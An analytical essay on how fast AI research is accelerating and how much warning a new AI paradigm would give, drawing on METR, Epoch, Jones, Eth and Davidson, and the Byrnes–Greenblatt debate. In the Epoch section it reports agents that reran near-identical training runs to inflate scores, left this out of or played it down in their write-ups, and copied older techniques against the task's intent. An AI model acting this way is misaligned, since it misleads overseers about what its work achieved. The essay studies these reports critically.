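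The fission literature shrank, but the number of AI preprints keeps growing, because most AI researchers work outside the leading companies and can study models that anyone can download. Some Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, also still describe their methods in detail. A modern Flyorov would have to look past the total number of papers and notice that certain people had stopped publishing, or that a promising method had disappeared from the companies' papers without any report that it had failed.

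Ideas also spread between companies in ways that citation indexes don't record. Researchers take them to new employers, and California, where many of the companies are based, generally does not enforce contracts that bar people from joining a competitor. Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, listed first and last on the GPT-3 paper, left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic in 2021. In 2025 Meta hired several of the people who had developed OpenAI's reasoning models. Rivals can also learn from a product that a method works, even if they have to reconstruct the details, as DeepSeek did with o1. Sometimes two companies develop the same ability independently, as Anthropic and OpenAI apparently did with hacking in April 2026.

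Secrecy can distort the measured lag in either direction. By Rethink Priorities' estimates, Gopher was ready about 11 months after GPT-3, and DeepMind then kept it private for another 11, while OpenAI had held its GPT-3 paper for only four. The formula for publication delay gives the 18-month lag that outsiders saw:

11 + 11 − 4 = 18

Here the follower waited longer than the leader to publish, so the field looked slower than it was. If the leader waits longer, the field looks faster than it is, and measured lags can shrink over the years even though followers aren't catching up any sooner.

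This may have happened with o1. Outsiders matched the model 4.3 months after OpenAI announced it. But Reuters had reported in November 2023 that some OpenAI staff saw an internal method called Q* as a possible breakthrough, and the company is widely believed to have developed that method into o1. Counted from that report, the lag was 14 months. The early version was presumably much weaker than the released model, so 14 months is too long an estimate of OpenAI's lead, but 4.3 months is probably too short.

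## What changes when AI systems do the follow-on research

Much of the delay after past discoveries came from people having to read about them, learn a method and build something of their own. AI agents (language models that can carry out long tasks with little supervision) now do a good share of this work in AI research. As they speed up some steps, the steps they can't shorten account for more of the remaining delay.

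### Which delays disappear

In the contagion model, researchers took 1.4 to 5 years to publish work using an idea after first encountering it, and they probably spent most of that time in training. An agent can read a paper in minutes. Once one copy has a method working, its developer can pass the code and notes to thousands of other copies, which then don't need the year of in-person training that physicists got from Freeman Dyson in Princeton. Agents can also write many variants of a method overnight.

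Testing those variants still takes computing power. A group that couldn't afford GPT-3's training run in 2020 would have gained little from faster programmers. Training a leading model can take months, however quickly someone wrote the code. Outside computing, doctors testing Casgevy had to follow each patient for at least a year. Somebody also has to judge whether a result is correct and worth building on, which took heart researchers well over a decade in Anversa's case. Agents also don't shorten delays that companies choose, such as the months DeepMind kept Gopher private.

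### The bottleneck formula

Suppose a share *s* of the work on a project goes *m* times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before. A project that used to take one unit of time now takes (1 − *s*) + *s*/*m*, so

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*m*)

The steps that agents can't speed up limit how much faster a whole project can go, which computer scientists know as Amdahl's law. A ten-month project might consist of eight months of reading, coding and analysis and a two-month training run. If agents did the eight months of work 100 times as fast, it would take about two and a half days. The whole project would then take just under 2.1 months, a speed-up of 4.8. Infinitely fast agents would raise the speed-up only to 5.

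| Share of work accelerated, *s* | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The formula treats *s* as fixed, but it would vary in real laboratories. An agent with good judgment might pick experiments that need less compute, or stop a failing run after a week. People may also have to check the agents' work, which adds time that wasn't in the original project.

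### Jones's model

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, sets out a fuller economic model of a laboratory with a fixed budget. Progress depends on the share of research tasks that machines perform, how productive they are at those tasks, and how badly a weak task holds back the rest. If *r* is the output on each task, then

rate of progress ∝ (average of *r*^θ)^(1/θ), with θ < 0

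The more negative θ is, the stronger the bottlenecks. At θ = −1 the formula is a harmonic mean, which depends most on the lowest values. Two equal inputs of 1 have a harmonic mean of 1, and if one becomes infinite, the mean rises only to 2. An earlier study that Jones co-wrote estimated θ at about −1 in the median scientific field, though it studied differences among the people on a team, not among their machines.

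With infinitely productive machines and θ = −1, the most that progress can speed up is

1 / (ρ × (1 − *s*ₓ))²

Here *s*ₓ is the share of the research budget initially spent on machines, which Jones takes to be a third, and ρ is the fraction of today's human tasks that people still do. If AI takes over none of those tasks but becomes infinitely good at everything machines already do, progress is 2.25 times as fast. The maximum speedup rises to 4 times if AI also takes over a quarter of the human tasks, 9 times if it takes over half, and 225 times if it takes over 90 percent. Jones concludes that a tenfold acceleration depends much more on how many tasks AI can do than on how well it does them.

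The bottleneck formula gives a limit of only 15, because one fifteenth of the original work remains when AI does 90 percent of the human tasks. Jones's 225 is the square of 15 because the laboratory saves the time that the automated tasks used to take and also spends the money saved on the tasks that remain. The larger figure applies to an AI company only if it can quickly use its savings to get more of whatever is still scarce. If the scarce resource is computing power and chips are in short supply, the smaller figure is probably closer.

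Even the limit of 2.25 applies only if intelligence can improve every machine in the laboratory. If AI performs only half of the machine tasks, and microscopes and particle accelerators do the other half as before, the limit drops to 1.44. AI research has a similar problem, since chips don't get faster when a cleverer agent designs the experiment they run.

### The acceleration at Anthropic

It is hard to tell from outside how much AI already speeds up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on 11 weeks of work inside the company, including about 15 interviews and access to internal data on test scores, compute and staff. METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic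 Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of it, so if Anthropic now makes two years of progress in one, AI would be responsible for about 0.8 of the extra year.

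Anthropic redacted evidence including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It said the information could help other developers speed up, which suggests it expects rivals to exploit a good idea quickly. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders can't check this because Anthropic withheld the analysis. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety.

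Anthropic's public statements were more cautious than its private ones. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic said only that it might soon meet its threshold for progress dramatically accelerated by AI. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met that threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

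A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger increase in researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that because capability depends on both training compute and algorithms, and compute growth hasn't sped up, algorithms must be improving about two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour must have become four to nine times as productive. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings Cotra's estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times.

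Cotra compares this to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would help less, because research is less efficient when many people work on a problem at once than when a few work on it for longer (the parallel penalty).

Cotra's square-root rule and the bottleneck formula can both fit the present but give very different predictions, so one measurement at today's level can't distinguish between them. Ignoring the growing difficulty of finding ideas, the square-root rule implies that making labour ten times as productive makes algorithmic progress 3.2 times as fast. The bottleneck formula gives the same result if *s* is 0.76. But if labour productivity rises to 100 times its original level, the square-root rule gives a speed-up of 10, while the bottleneck formula gives 4.0 and can never exceed 4.2.

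Tom Davidson interprets the evidence similarly in *Updates from METR report* (2026). A twofold speed-up without faster growth in compute counts against the strongest bottleneck views, under which extra labour should have made little difference. Davidson thinks it was always more plausible that a shortage of compute would start to slow progress somewhat later, and nothing METR published rules that out.

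### How much of the work AI can lead

Anthropic estimated in September that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. People supervised this work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The 26 percent figure is not an estimate of *s*. If AI had accelerated only the work it led, the total speed-up could not have exceeded 1/(1 − 0.26), or 1.35. A real doubling would have to come largely from AI helping with work that people still lead.

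*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement.) That is a strong forecast to base on a short series of self-ratings, and the tasks that agents take over last may well be the hardest.

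Another measure is the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report for METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year, on largely software tasks. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. If the trend continued for another year, they would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

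Progress on judgment is harder to see. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models had to design new evaluations of AI. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, but the value of a new research direction may not be clear for months.

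### Inventing a method and copying one

Epoch AI tested whether agents could complete a whole research project, from idea to result (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each had to invent a new method for the later stages of training a language model, using 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Epoch compared their work with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper.

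By a generous count, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's improvement over a strong baseline. But the method made training much slower, and Sol seems to have copied older techniques it had access to. After adjusting for the extra time and excluding parts that violated the spirit of the task, Epoch credited the method with 15 percent. Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, which is effectively no improvement.

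Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to look good by luck. Both had acknowledged in their notes that this would inflate the scores, but Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and Sol's left them out. A person therefore had to check everything, and that kind of checking limits the speed-up.

In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues reported a similar problem in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* Agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results.

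Epoch's follow-up only partly supports reading these tests as evidence that agents are bad at making breakthroughs but good at exploiting other people's. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, showed signs of having memorized the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score of all by rebuilding part of the method. Knowing the idea probably helped, though Astra was also a stronger model. Implementing the idea was still difficult. Fable 5.1 tried but gave up after several bad experiments, and Fable 5 fell short of the published result even when Epoch gave it the text of the paper.

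Two questions and one training method are a small sample, and these models are already out of date. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), a later Epoch study, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

Follow-on work should still be easier to automate than the search for a new paradigm, because it usually starts with a method that works and a score to beat. The physicists who improved on the first cuprate superconductor had the same advantage. A clear score to beat isn't always enough, since the agents in Epoch's test also had one. AI systems have also done original work, proving new results in mathematics, where a computer can check the proof. The evidence so far fits the claim that agents speed up follow-on work most when trials take few resources and a false success is easy to catch.

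### The feedback loop

Unlike research on superconductors, follow-on research in AI produces systems that can do more research. Byrnes thinks a new kind of AI could take off suddenly without such self-improvement, but many forecasts of a fast takeoff depend on it.

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson imagine that AI has fully automated AI research while the supply of chips stays constant. Better software lets the same chips run more and better automated researchers, who then improve the software again. Diminishing returns slow this feedback loop, because each further improvement takes more effort to find.

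In a simplified version of their model, the outcome depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles. If the automated workforce grows in proportion to software efficiency, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. If *r* is 1.5, each takes 79 percent as long. If the first takes three months, the model predicts an unlimited number of doublings within 14.5 months, so something outside the model would have to stop the acceleration. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, and progress slows.

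To estimate whether *r* is above or below 1, Eth and Davidson compare how fast software efficiency and research effort have grown. They estimate that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months, which is between estimates of eight months for training them and roughly four for running them. They conclude that software efficiency has probably grown faster than research effort, which would put *r* above 1.

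The main objection is that the compute for experiments was also growing fast during this period, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the additional compute. Eth and Davidson accept that fixed compute would limit the number of experiments, and that training each new generation could take months. They answer that better algorithms have repeatedly reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs, and could continue to do so.

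That answer is weaker if much of the gain from new algorithms appears only at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues attributed 88 percent of the efficiency gains they examined to two changes of this kind. If the supply of chips stayed constant, this source of progress could largely stop, a possibility Davidson also raises in the November post. METR's findings made Davidson much more inclined to expect full automation soon, but only moderately more inclined to expect an explosion afterwards. Davidson adds that progress would become two to three times as fast even without an explosion, and thinks society couldn't handle that either.

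### The milestones in AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published the AI 2027 scenario in April 2025, along with a separate forecast of takeoff speed. The forecast gives each milestone a research multiplier, which is the speed of algorithmic progress relative to progress by human researchers alone. The last column of the table uses the bottleneck formula to calculate what share of the work AI would have to accelerate to reach each multiplier, even if it did that share infinitely fast.

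| Milestone | What the AI can do | Research multiplier | Minimum share accelerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best engineers' coding, faster and more cheaply | 5 | 80% |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All the thinking in AI research, as well as the best people | 25 | 96% |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, far better than the best people | 250 | 99.6% |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every kind of thinking, far better than the best people | 2,000 | 99.95% |

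The forecasters estimate how long people alone would take to get from one milestone to the next, then divide that time by the multiplier, which rises along the way. If people would need 20 years to get from the second milestone to the third, and the multiplier climbs steadily from 25 to 250, the step takes just under four months. The median forecast for getting from superhuman coder to superintelligence is about one year.

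The multipliers are judgments, and the later ones require AI to speed up almost every part of research. At a multiplier of 2,000, waiting for chips to finish experiments could take at most 1/2,000 of the time that research takes today. The forecasters can reply that a much better researcher would need far fewer experiments and so would spend less time waiting. That is reasonable up to a point, but nobody has observed such a researcher. Mowshowitz notes that the twofold speed-up at Anthropic came several months ahead of the AI 2027 timeline. This makes the early part of the forecast more credible but is little evidence about multipliers of 250 or 2,000.

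### What agents choose to work on

All of these models represent research as going faster or slower, but AI may also change which discoveries get follow-on work. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI-assisted research covered a 4.6 percent narrower range of topics. It also led to 22 percent less follow-on engagement, measured by how often papers that cite the same work also cite each other.

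This is probably because AI works best where there is already plenty of data, which draws people towards established problems. But scientists who adopt AI may differ from their colleagues in other ways, and most of the papers predate today's agents, which could be better at finding neglected literature. If the pattern does carry over to agents, they would quickly use up the ideas on popular topics and leave unused ideas elsewhere largely untouched. A hidden jump could still come from those remaining ideas, and the group that found it could use fast agents to exploit it.

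## The dispute over how much warning a new kind of AI would give

One of those neglected ideas could be a new paradigm, as different from language models as language models are from earlier programs. Forecasters disagree about how much time would pass between people noticing such an idea and facing superintelligence. Some expect a few years, while others think there might be no warning.

### A simple algorithm that nobody has found

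Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, predicts that language models will never become superintelligent, but that a method resembling the brain's will. Once such a method does anything impressive, he expects it to need only 0 to 30 more person-years of research to reach superintelligence. By his reading, the AI 2027 scenario puts millions of person-years into the same gap. In calendar time he allows zero to two years, and he wouldn't rule out a single training run that covers the whole distance. His argument has five premises:

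1. A fairly simple learning algorithm produces human intelligence, and nobody has found it yet.
2. The algorithm doesn't work by imitating people, so most of the difficulty lies in reaching human level at all.
3. It needs very little computing power.
4. Once it works, developers can easily take it beyond the human level.
5. Nothing slow stands between the first impressive system and superintelligence.

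Byrnes bases his case for a simple algorithm on the human brain. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, consists of about 100 million repeating units, and he thinks it starts out nearly blank and learns from experience. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome, which is small, and they changed little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet this one design let humans invent farming, science and rockets. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories of how the cortex works, but no simulation based on them can do anything of practical use. Byrnes infers that neuroscientists are still missing the main idea.

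Language models get most of their ability from imitating human text. Byrnes argues that this quickly brings them to a high level but then leaves them stuck near what people already know. People learn differently. They usually ask what a baffling remark means rather than start repeating it, and children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language to copy created their own sign language. Byrnes compares brain-like AI to AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself. Getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled player took a lot of work, but making it far better than any human took little more.

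Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could train and run a human-level system. He puts the training compute at less than a thousandth of GPT-4's, or about 2 × 10²² operations. In practice, he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, a common AI chip, for a couple of weeks. At full speed, ten H100s perform about 1.2 × 10²² operations in two weeks, so the two guesses roughly agree. Both depend on his opinions about what the brain computes, which he doesn't defend in the post. One reader objected that the brain has around 100 trillion connections. At one byte each, they would fill about 3,000 times the memory of a top gaming card. If Byrnes is right, tens of thousands of groups could train such a system, and a government that monitored every large data centre might not notice.

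The premise about bottlenecks does the most work. For progress to be gradual, something has to hold the method back after it becomes impressive, even through hundreds of person-years of experiments, and Byrnes can't see what that would be. Developers could add more artificial neurons, run them faster, or copy a trained system and merge what the copies learn. If they got stuck on a detail, they could consult some 100,000 neuroscience papers, which he thinks would quickly become useful once somebody understood the outline. He borrows a formula from Bostrom:

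rate of improvement = research effort / difficulty of improving the system

In AI 2027, progress is difficult and keeps getting harder, but automated researchers increase the research effort even faster. Byrnes's argument for a sudden takeoff relies only on progress being relatively easy.

However, his estimate only covers the time after the new method becomes impressive. By "impressive" he means, roughly, able to do useful intellectual work that language models can't. The estimate leaves out the earlier years of research, when the method might look like a minor branch of AI. This makes it easier to defend, but also makes it depend on how good language models are. The more they can do, the closer a new method has to be to superintelligence before it counts as impressive. Language models have improved a great deal since he wrote in June 2025, so by his own reasoning the new method would now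 give even less warning. On the other hand, people who have seen language models break into computer systems are probably quicker to take the next kind of AI seriously.

### Greenblatt's reply

Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research wrote the longest reply under the post. He expects takeoff to last six months to a few years, depending on how one defines it, with some chance that it lasts about a decade. His estimate doesn't depend much on language models becoming superintelligent. His main reason is that developers usually get a bad version of a technology before a good one.

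In the reply, Greenblatt grants that the new method might have a simple core but denies that it would therefore mature quickly. He writes that someone could explain much of how modern language models work in a 30-page guide, yet the models took many years of research to develop. He also thinks the brain is considerably more complicated than these models.

He suggests that improving efficiency could be the slow step that Byrnes can't find. The first version of a brain-like algorithm might need 1,000 times as much compute as a brain to match a top expert, and closing that gap would take time. He expects that, well over a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody will use a much larger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research. If so, the new method would first become useful at a company with many chips, where outsiders would be more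 likely to notice it.

Developers could also combine the new method with language models. Greenblatt thinks even the brain's algorithm would do better with some modification and a huge amount of good human text to imitate. The combination would give useful results early, while the new part was still weak. Byrnes replied that forced imitation would hinder a system that learns by understanding, and that any mixture would probably be no better than a language model. Existing AI systems partly support Greenblatt's view. The original AlphaGo learned from human games before it played against itself, and today's reasoning models are trained to imitate text before reinforcement learning. But AlphaGo Zero, which came later and learned without human games, played better, as Byrnes would expect.

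Greenblatt and Byrnes also read the history of Go differently. Byrnes compared language models to the older Go programs and his new paradigm to AlphaGo, though he admitted that the analogy was imperfect. Greenblatt made the stronger argument. He pointed out that, by that analogy, language models would automate much human work first, and the new method would then need a year or two and vast computing resources to beat the best people, which is quite different from the scenario of a small team in a basement.

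He also used Go to estimate how much compute it takes to cross the range of human ability. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, AlphaGo Zero went from roughly the level of the 1,000th best player to somewhat above the best, while the total compute used grew less than threefold. From this he estimated that a tenfold increase in compute raised skill by 2 to 4 human standard deviations. For AI in general, he expects a gain of about 1.2 standard deviations once it matches top people, which he discusses at length in *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (Greenblatt, 2025).

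These figures can be turned into a rough time. Suppose that a skilled person is 2 standard deviations above the median and a strongly superhuman system is 7.5 above it, as in Greenblatt's Go example. The gap is 5.5. He puts two years of AI progress at perhaps a 400-fold gain in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips. That is 20-fold a year, or 1.3 tenfold increases. If each tenfold increase is worth *g* standard deviations, then

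years to cross the gap = 5.5 / (1.3 × *g*)

This gives 3.5 years if *g* is 1.2, and about one year if *g* is 4. Greenblatt can easily imagine a *g* of up to 6, which would make the crossing take about eight months. Byrnes would reject the 20-fold rate because it comes from language models. A standard deviation among Go players may also mean little in other fields. Still, the calculation shows that the length of the crossing depends heavily on *g*, which nobody can know for a method that doesn't exist.

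Greenblatt estimates about a 3 percent chance that a team with fewer than 32 H100s will go from unimpressive AI to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group has built powerful AI. He considers a milder version more likely, giving about a 10 percent chance that AI will suddenly advance by at least two years' worth of ordinary progress before it can fully automate AI research. He thinks people in AI safety tend to underrate this possibility.

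### Would a worse version come first?

In February 2018, before the first GPT model appeared, Christiano argued on economic grounds that AI progress would be gradual. He reasoned that if a company can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone could almost certainly have profited by raising half as much to train an AI that would only transform it. The argument requires that the slightly worse AI be feasible earlier and worth nearly as much, and that well-funded groups be looking for it. Competitors would then achieve a large gain in small steps, taking each as soon as it became possible.

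Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of the sudden view, answered in written conversations with Christiano in September 2021. He mostly attacked the idea that a slightly worse system is worth nearly as much. He argued that nobody had launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95 percent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He also argued that chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery of humans but haven't got a tenth of the way to the Moon.

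His best example is the nuclear chain reaction, which one pile of uranium can sustain while an almost identical pile cannot. If each neutron in a pile leads to *k* new ones on average, then after *n* generations the number of neutrons is multiplied by *k*ⁿ. Over 10,000 generations, a *k* of 0.999 cuts the number to about one 22,000th, while a *k* of 1.001 multiplies it by about 22,000.

The example supports Yudkowsky less than it seems to. Fermi's team in Chicago measured the neutrons as it stacked the pile and could predict roughly which layer would start the reaction, though almost nobody outside the project knew it was coming. Christiano likewise expects the equivalent of *k* to rise visibly. He expects AI at some point to double the speed of the whole field of AI research, then perhaps double it again six months later, and again three months after that. METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up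 at Anthropic looks much like the first doubling, at least within one company.

Yudkowsky also doubted that competitors would be working on the approach that turned out to matter. Other companies were spending billions on better software when DeepMind built AlphaGo, but he knew of no other team with similar size and computing power that was trying to build anything like it. He thinks the decisive AI could likewise be an odd prototype built outside the main industry. Christiano answered that Go had seen such a big jump because so little effort had gone into it before. During the discussion he raised his estimate of that jump from about five or six years of progress to about ten, but he expected far more money to go into AI, leaving fewer easy gains. He considered nuclear weapons the most extreme plausible case, and noted that the country that built them accounted for about 35 percent of the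 world's spending on munitions.

However, even a rich industry can leave a large gain unclaimed for years. In the same conversations, Christiano predicted that competitors would erode Nvidia's very high markup on AI chips, but four years later its gross margin was higher. This is evidence against his assumption that competition quickly removes an advantage, though only indirect evidence, because new chips take longer to develop than new algorithms.

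His predictions about coding assistants have held up better. He expected poor ones, then slightly better ones, which would speed up programming a great deal before anything catastrophic happened, and that is a fair description of the years since. Yudkowsky said that neither five years of stagnation nor a huge leap within two would greatly surprise him, so the same events barely count against his view. Greenblatt argues that gradualists predicted the enormous sums companies now spend on AI, while those who expected a sudden takeoff predicted nothing in particular about investment. He treats this as evidence of about two to one for the gradual side, which should lower someone's confidence in a sudden takeoff from 50 percent to 33 percent, or from 90 percent to 82 percent.

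The argument that competition would provide warning is most convincing where many groups are trying similar things, as with language models, where rivals have often matched improvements within months. It is weaker for a brain-like algorithm based on neuroscience, because work that is recognized late often comes from another discipline. If large companies aren't funding that research, we can infer little from their rivalry about how many useful ideas remain in it.

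### When the computers already exist

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, answers people who take comfort in the idea that AI still needs a new paradigm. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks the first human-level AI may use deep learning but not language models. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else. Alexander argues that neither view implies a long wait.

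He thinks developers spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up. They have now built the data centres, so if someone invents a new paradigm in 2030, any leading company willing to bet on it could quickly give it enough compute to train models the size of a human brain.

This is a good argument that the next delay will be shorter, but a shortage of compute doesn't explain the year it took to get from the transformer to GPT-1. Alexander's list of landmarks includes training with human feedback, which turned language models into usable chatbots in 2022. A new paradigm might need similar additions, and it might run badly on chips designed for the old one. AI agents could help with such problems, but testing the solutions would still cause some delay.

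Alexander doesn't expect a jump, either. He thinks companies won't risk much on alternatives while language models keep improving with scale. If scaling stops working, he expects them to spend a few months trying proposals they already have, after which progress will resume where it left off. But a stock of untested proposals is the kind of thing that could make a jump possible. Alexander bases his view on past paradigms, which continued an existing trend, but there have been very few of them.

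### Testing the waiting-time rule

Alexander's estimate of when a new paradigm will arrive uses Lindy's law. Suppose we are looking at a random moment in the gap between two paradigms, which has lasted *t*₀ years so far and will last *T* more. The fraction of the gap that has passed, *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *T*), is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. *T* is at most *t* whenever that fraction is at least *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*), so

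P(arrival within *t* years) = 1 − *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*) = *t*/(*t*₀ + *t*)

With *t*₀ = 9 for the transformer, this gives Alexander's 25 percent chance within three years. The same formula follows if new paradigms arrive at a constant but unknown rate, every rate seems equally likely at first, and the only evidence is that none has come for nine years.

The answer depends heavily on how big an advance AI still needs. The table applies the formula to four landmarks from Alexander's list.

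| Advance as big as | Age in 2026 | Chance within 3 years | 25% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought reasoning, 2024 | 2 years | 60% | 8 months |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 years | 25% | 3 years |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 years | 16% | 5 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron, 1967 | 59 years | 5% | 20 years |

The multi-layer perceptron was an early neural network with several layers. Under the rule, the wait would be decades if AI needs an advance that basic, but almost nothing if a new training technique is enough. Alexander reasonably chose the middle two rows because they match what LeCun and Marcus say is missing, but we can't use the formula to check whether LeCun and Marcus are right.

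People also ask about the next paradigm now, rather than at a random moment, because AI is advancing quickly and attracting huge sums. Both should raise the chance of finding one. Alexander accepts this and calls his figures an upper bound on the wait. He adds that new ideas may be getting harder to find, but that growth in the number of researchers usually offsets this, keeping the time between advances about constant. In his list, however, the gaps shrink from 43 years, between the perceptron and deep learning, to seven, five and then two, although the later advances were arguably smaller.

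The rule gives the chance of a new paradigm, not of superintelligence. The next paradigm might do little more than make AI better at controlling robots. If it had an even chance of leading to superintelligence, the 25 percent for the transformer row would fall to about 12.5 percent. Byrnes estimates, without much confidence, that his own paradigm will arrive in 5 to 25 years, and he doubts that anyone will reach it in under five.

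### The Riemann hypothesis as an example

Byrnes had to explain how a simple, valuable idea could go undiscovered in a field with so much money. One of his examples was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Nobody had found a proof, even though it would have brought lasting fame and a $1 million prize. He wrote that even billions of dollars of corporate research might not have produced one, and that the proof needn't be complicated, since many proofs look elegant once discovered.

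On 20 November 2026, 17 months after his post, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof on his website. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) quotes his statement: "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof". Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof ran to 17 million lines, and that independent mathematicians announced the next day that several proof-checkers had accepted it.

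The example still supports Byrnes's basic point that failing to find something is weak evidence that it doesn't exist. The hypothesis was provable all along, yet neither the prize nor 167 years of effort by very able people had produced a proof. Byrnes left open whether industrial-scale effort would succeed, and the answer is now more encouraging, because an AI company with enormous resources helped solve the problem. The same kind of effort may work on other hard problems that individual researchers have failed to solve.

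The proof doesn't help his case for simplicity. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop", passed 250,000 pages. Lean proofs spell out tiny steps, and somebody may yet find a short argument, but for now the answer looks enormous. If the missing AI algorithm were similarly complex, 30 person-years would probably not be enough to turn it into a superintelligence.

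Byrnes also expected language models to remain ordinary research aids, like code editors. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search towards a setting where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. That is more than a code editor does, and it makes it easier to believe that language models could help find the next paradigm, which might bring it sooner. Byrnes anticipated this point and said he isn't sure he cares who finds it, because his concern is with what happens afterwards. But it matters for warning time, because people would already have seen what such models can do, and whoever had the new idea could also use the models to work on it.

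Work on the Riemann hypothesis alone gave little reason to expect a proof that November, but there was more reason to expect one from following AI in mathematics, since OpenAI had released a solution to another of the million-dollar problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September. As with the first Atlantic flight, the trend in the general technology was more useful. However, AI research has no equivalent of the overnight check, because a company can't run a proof-checker on an obscure learning algorithm to find out if it will become superintelligent.

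### Observations that would divide the positions

Byrnes and Greenblatt make different predictions about several things that people could observe.

| What to observe | If warning will be short | If warning will be long |
|---|---|---|
| Compute behind the new method's first impressive result | About ten chips | A large cluster |
| Effect of adding human text to the new method | No better than a language model | Useful results while the method is still weak |
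| Gain from ten times the compute near human level | 4 or more standard deviations | About 1 |
| Use of the new method before superintelligence | Almost none | Products, or automated research, for a year or more |
| Language models | They stop short of doing research on their own | They reach that point first |

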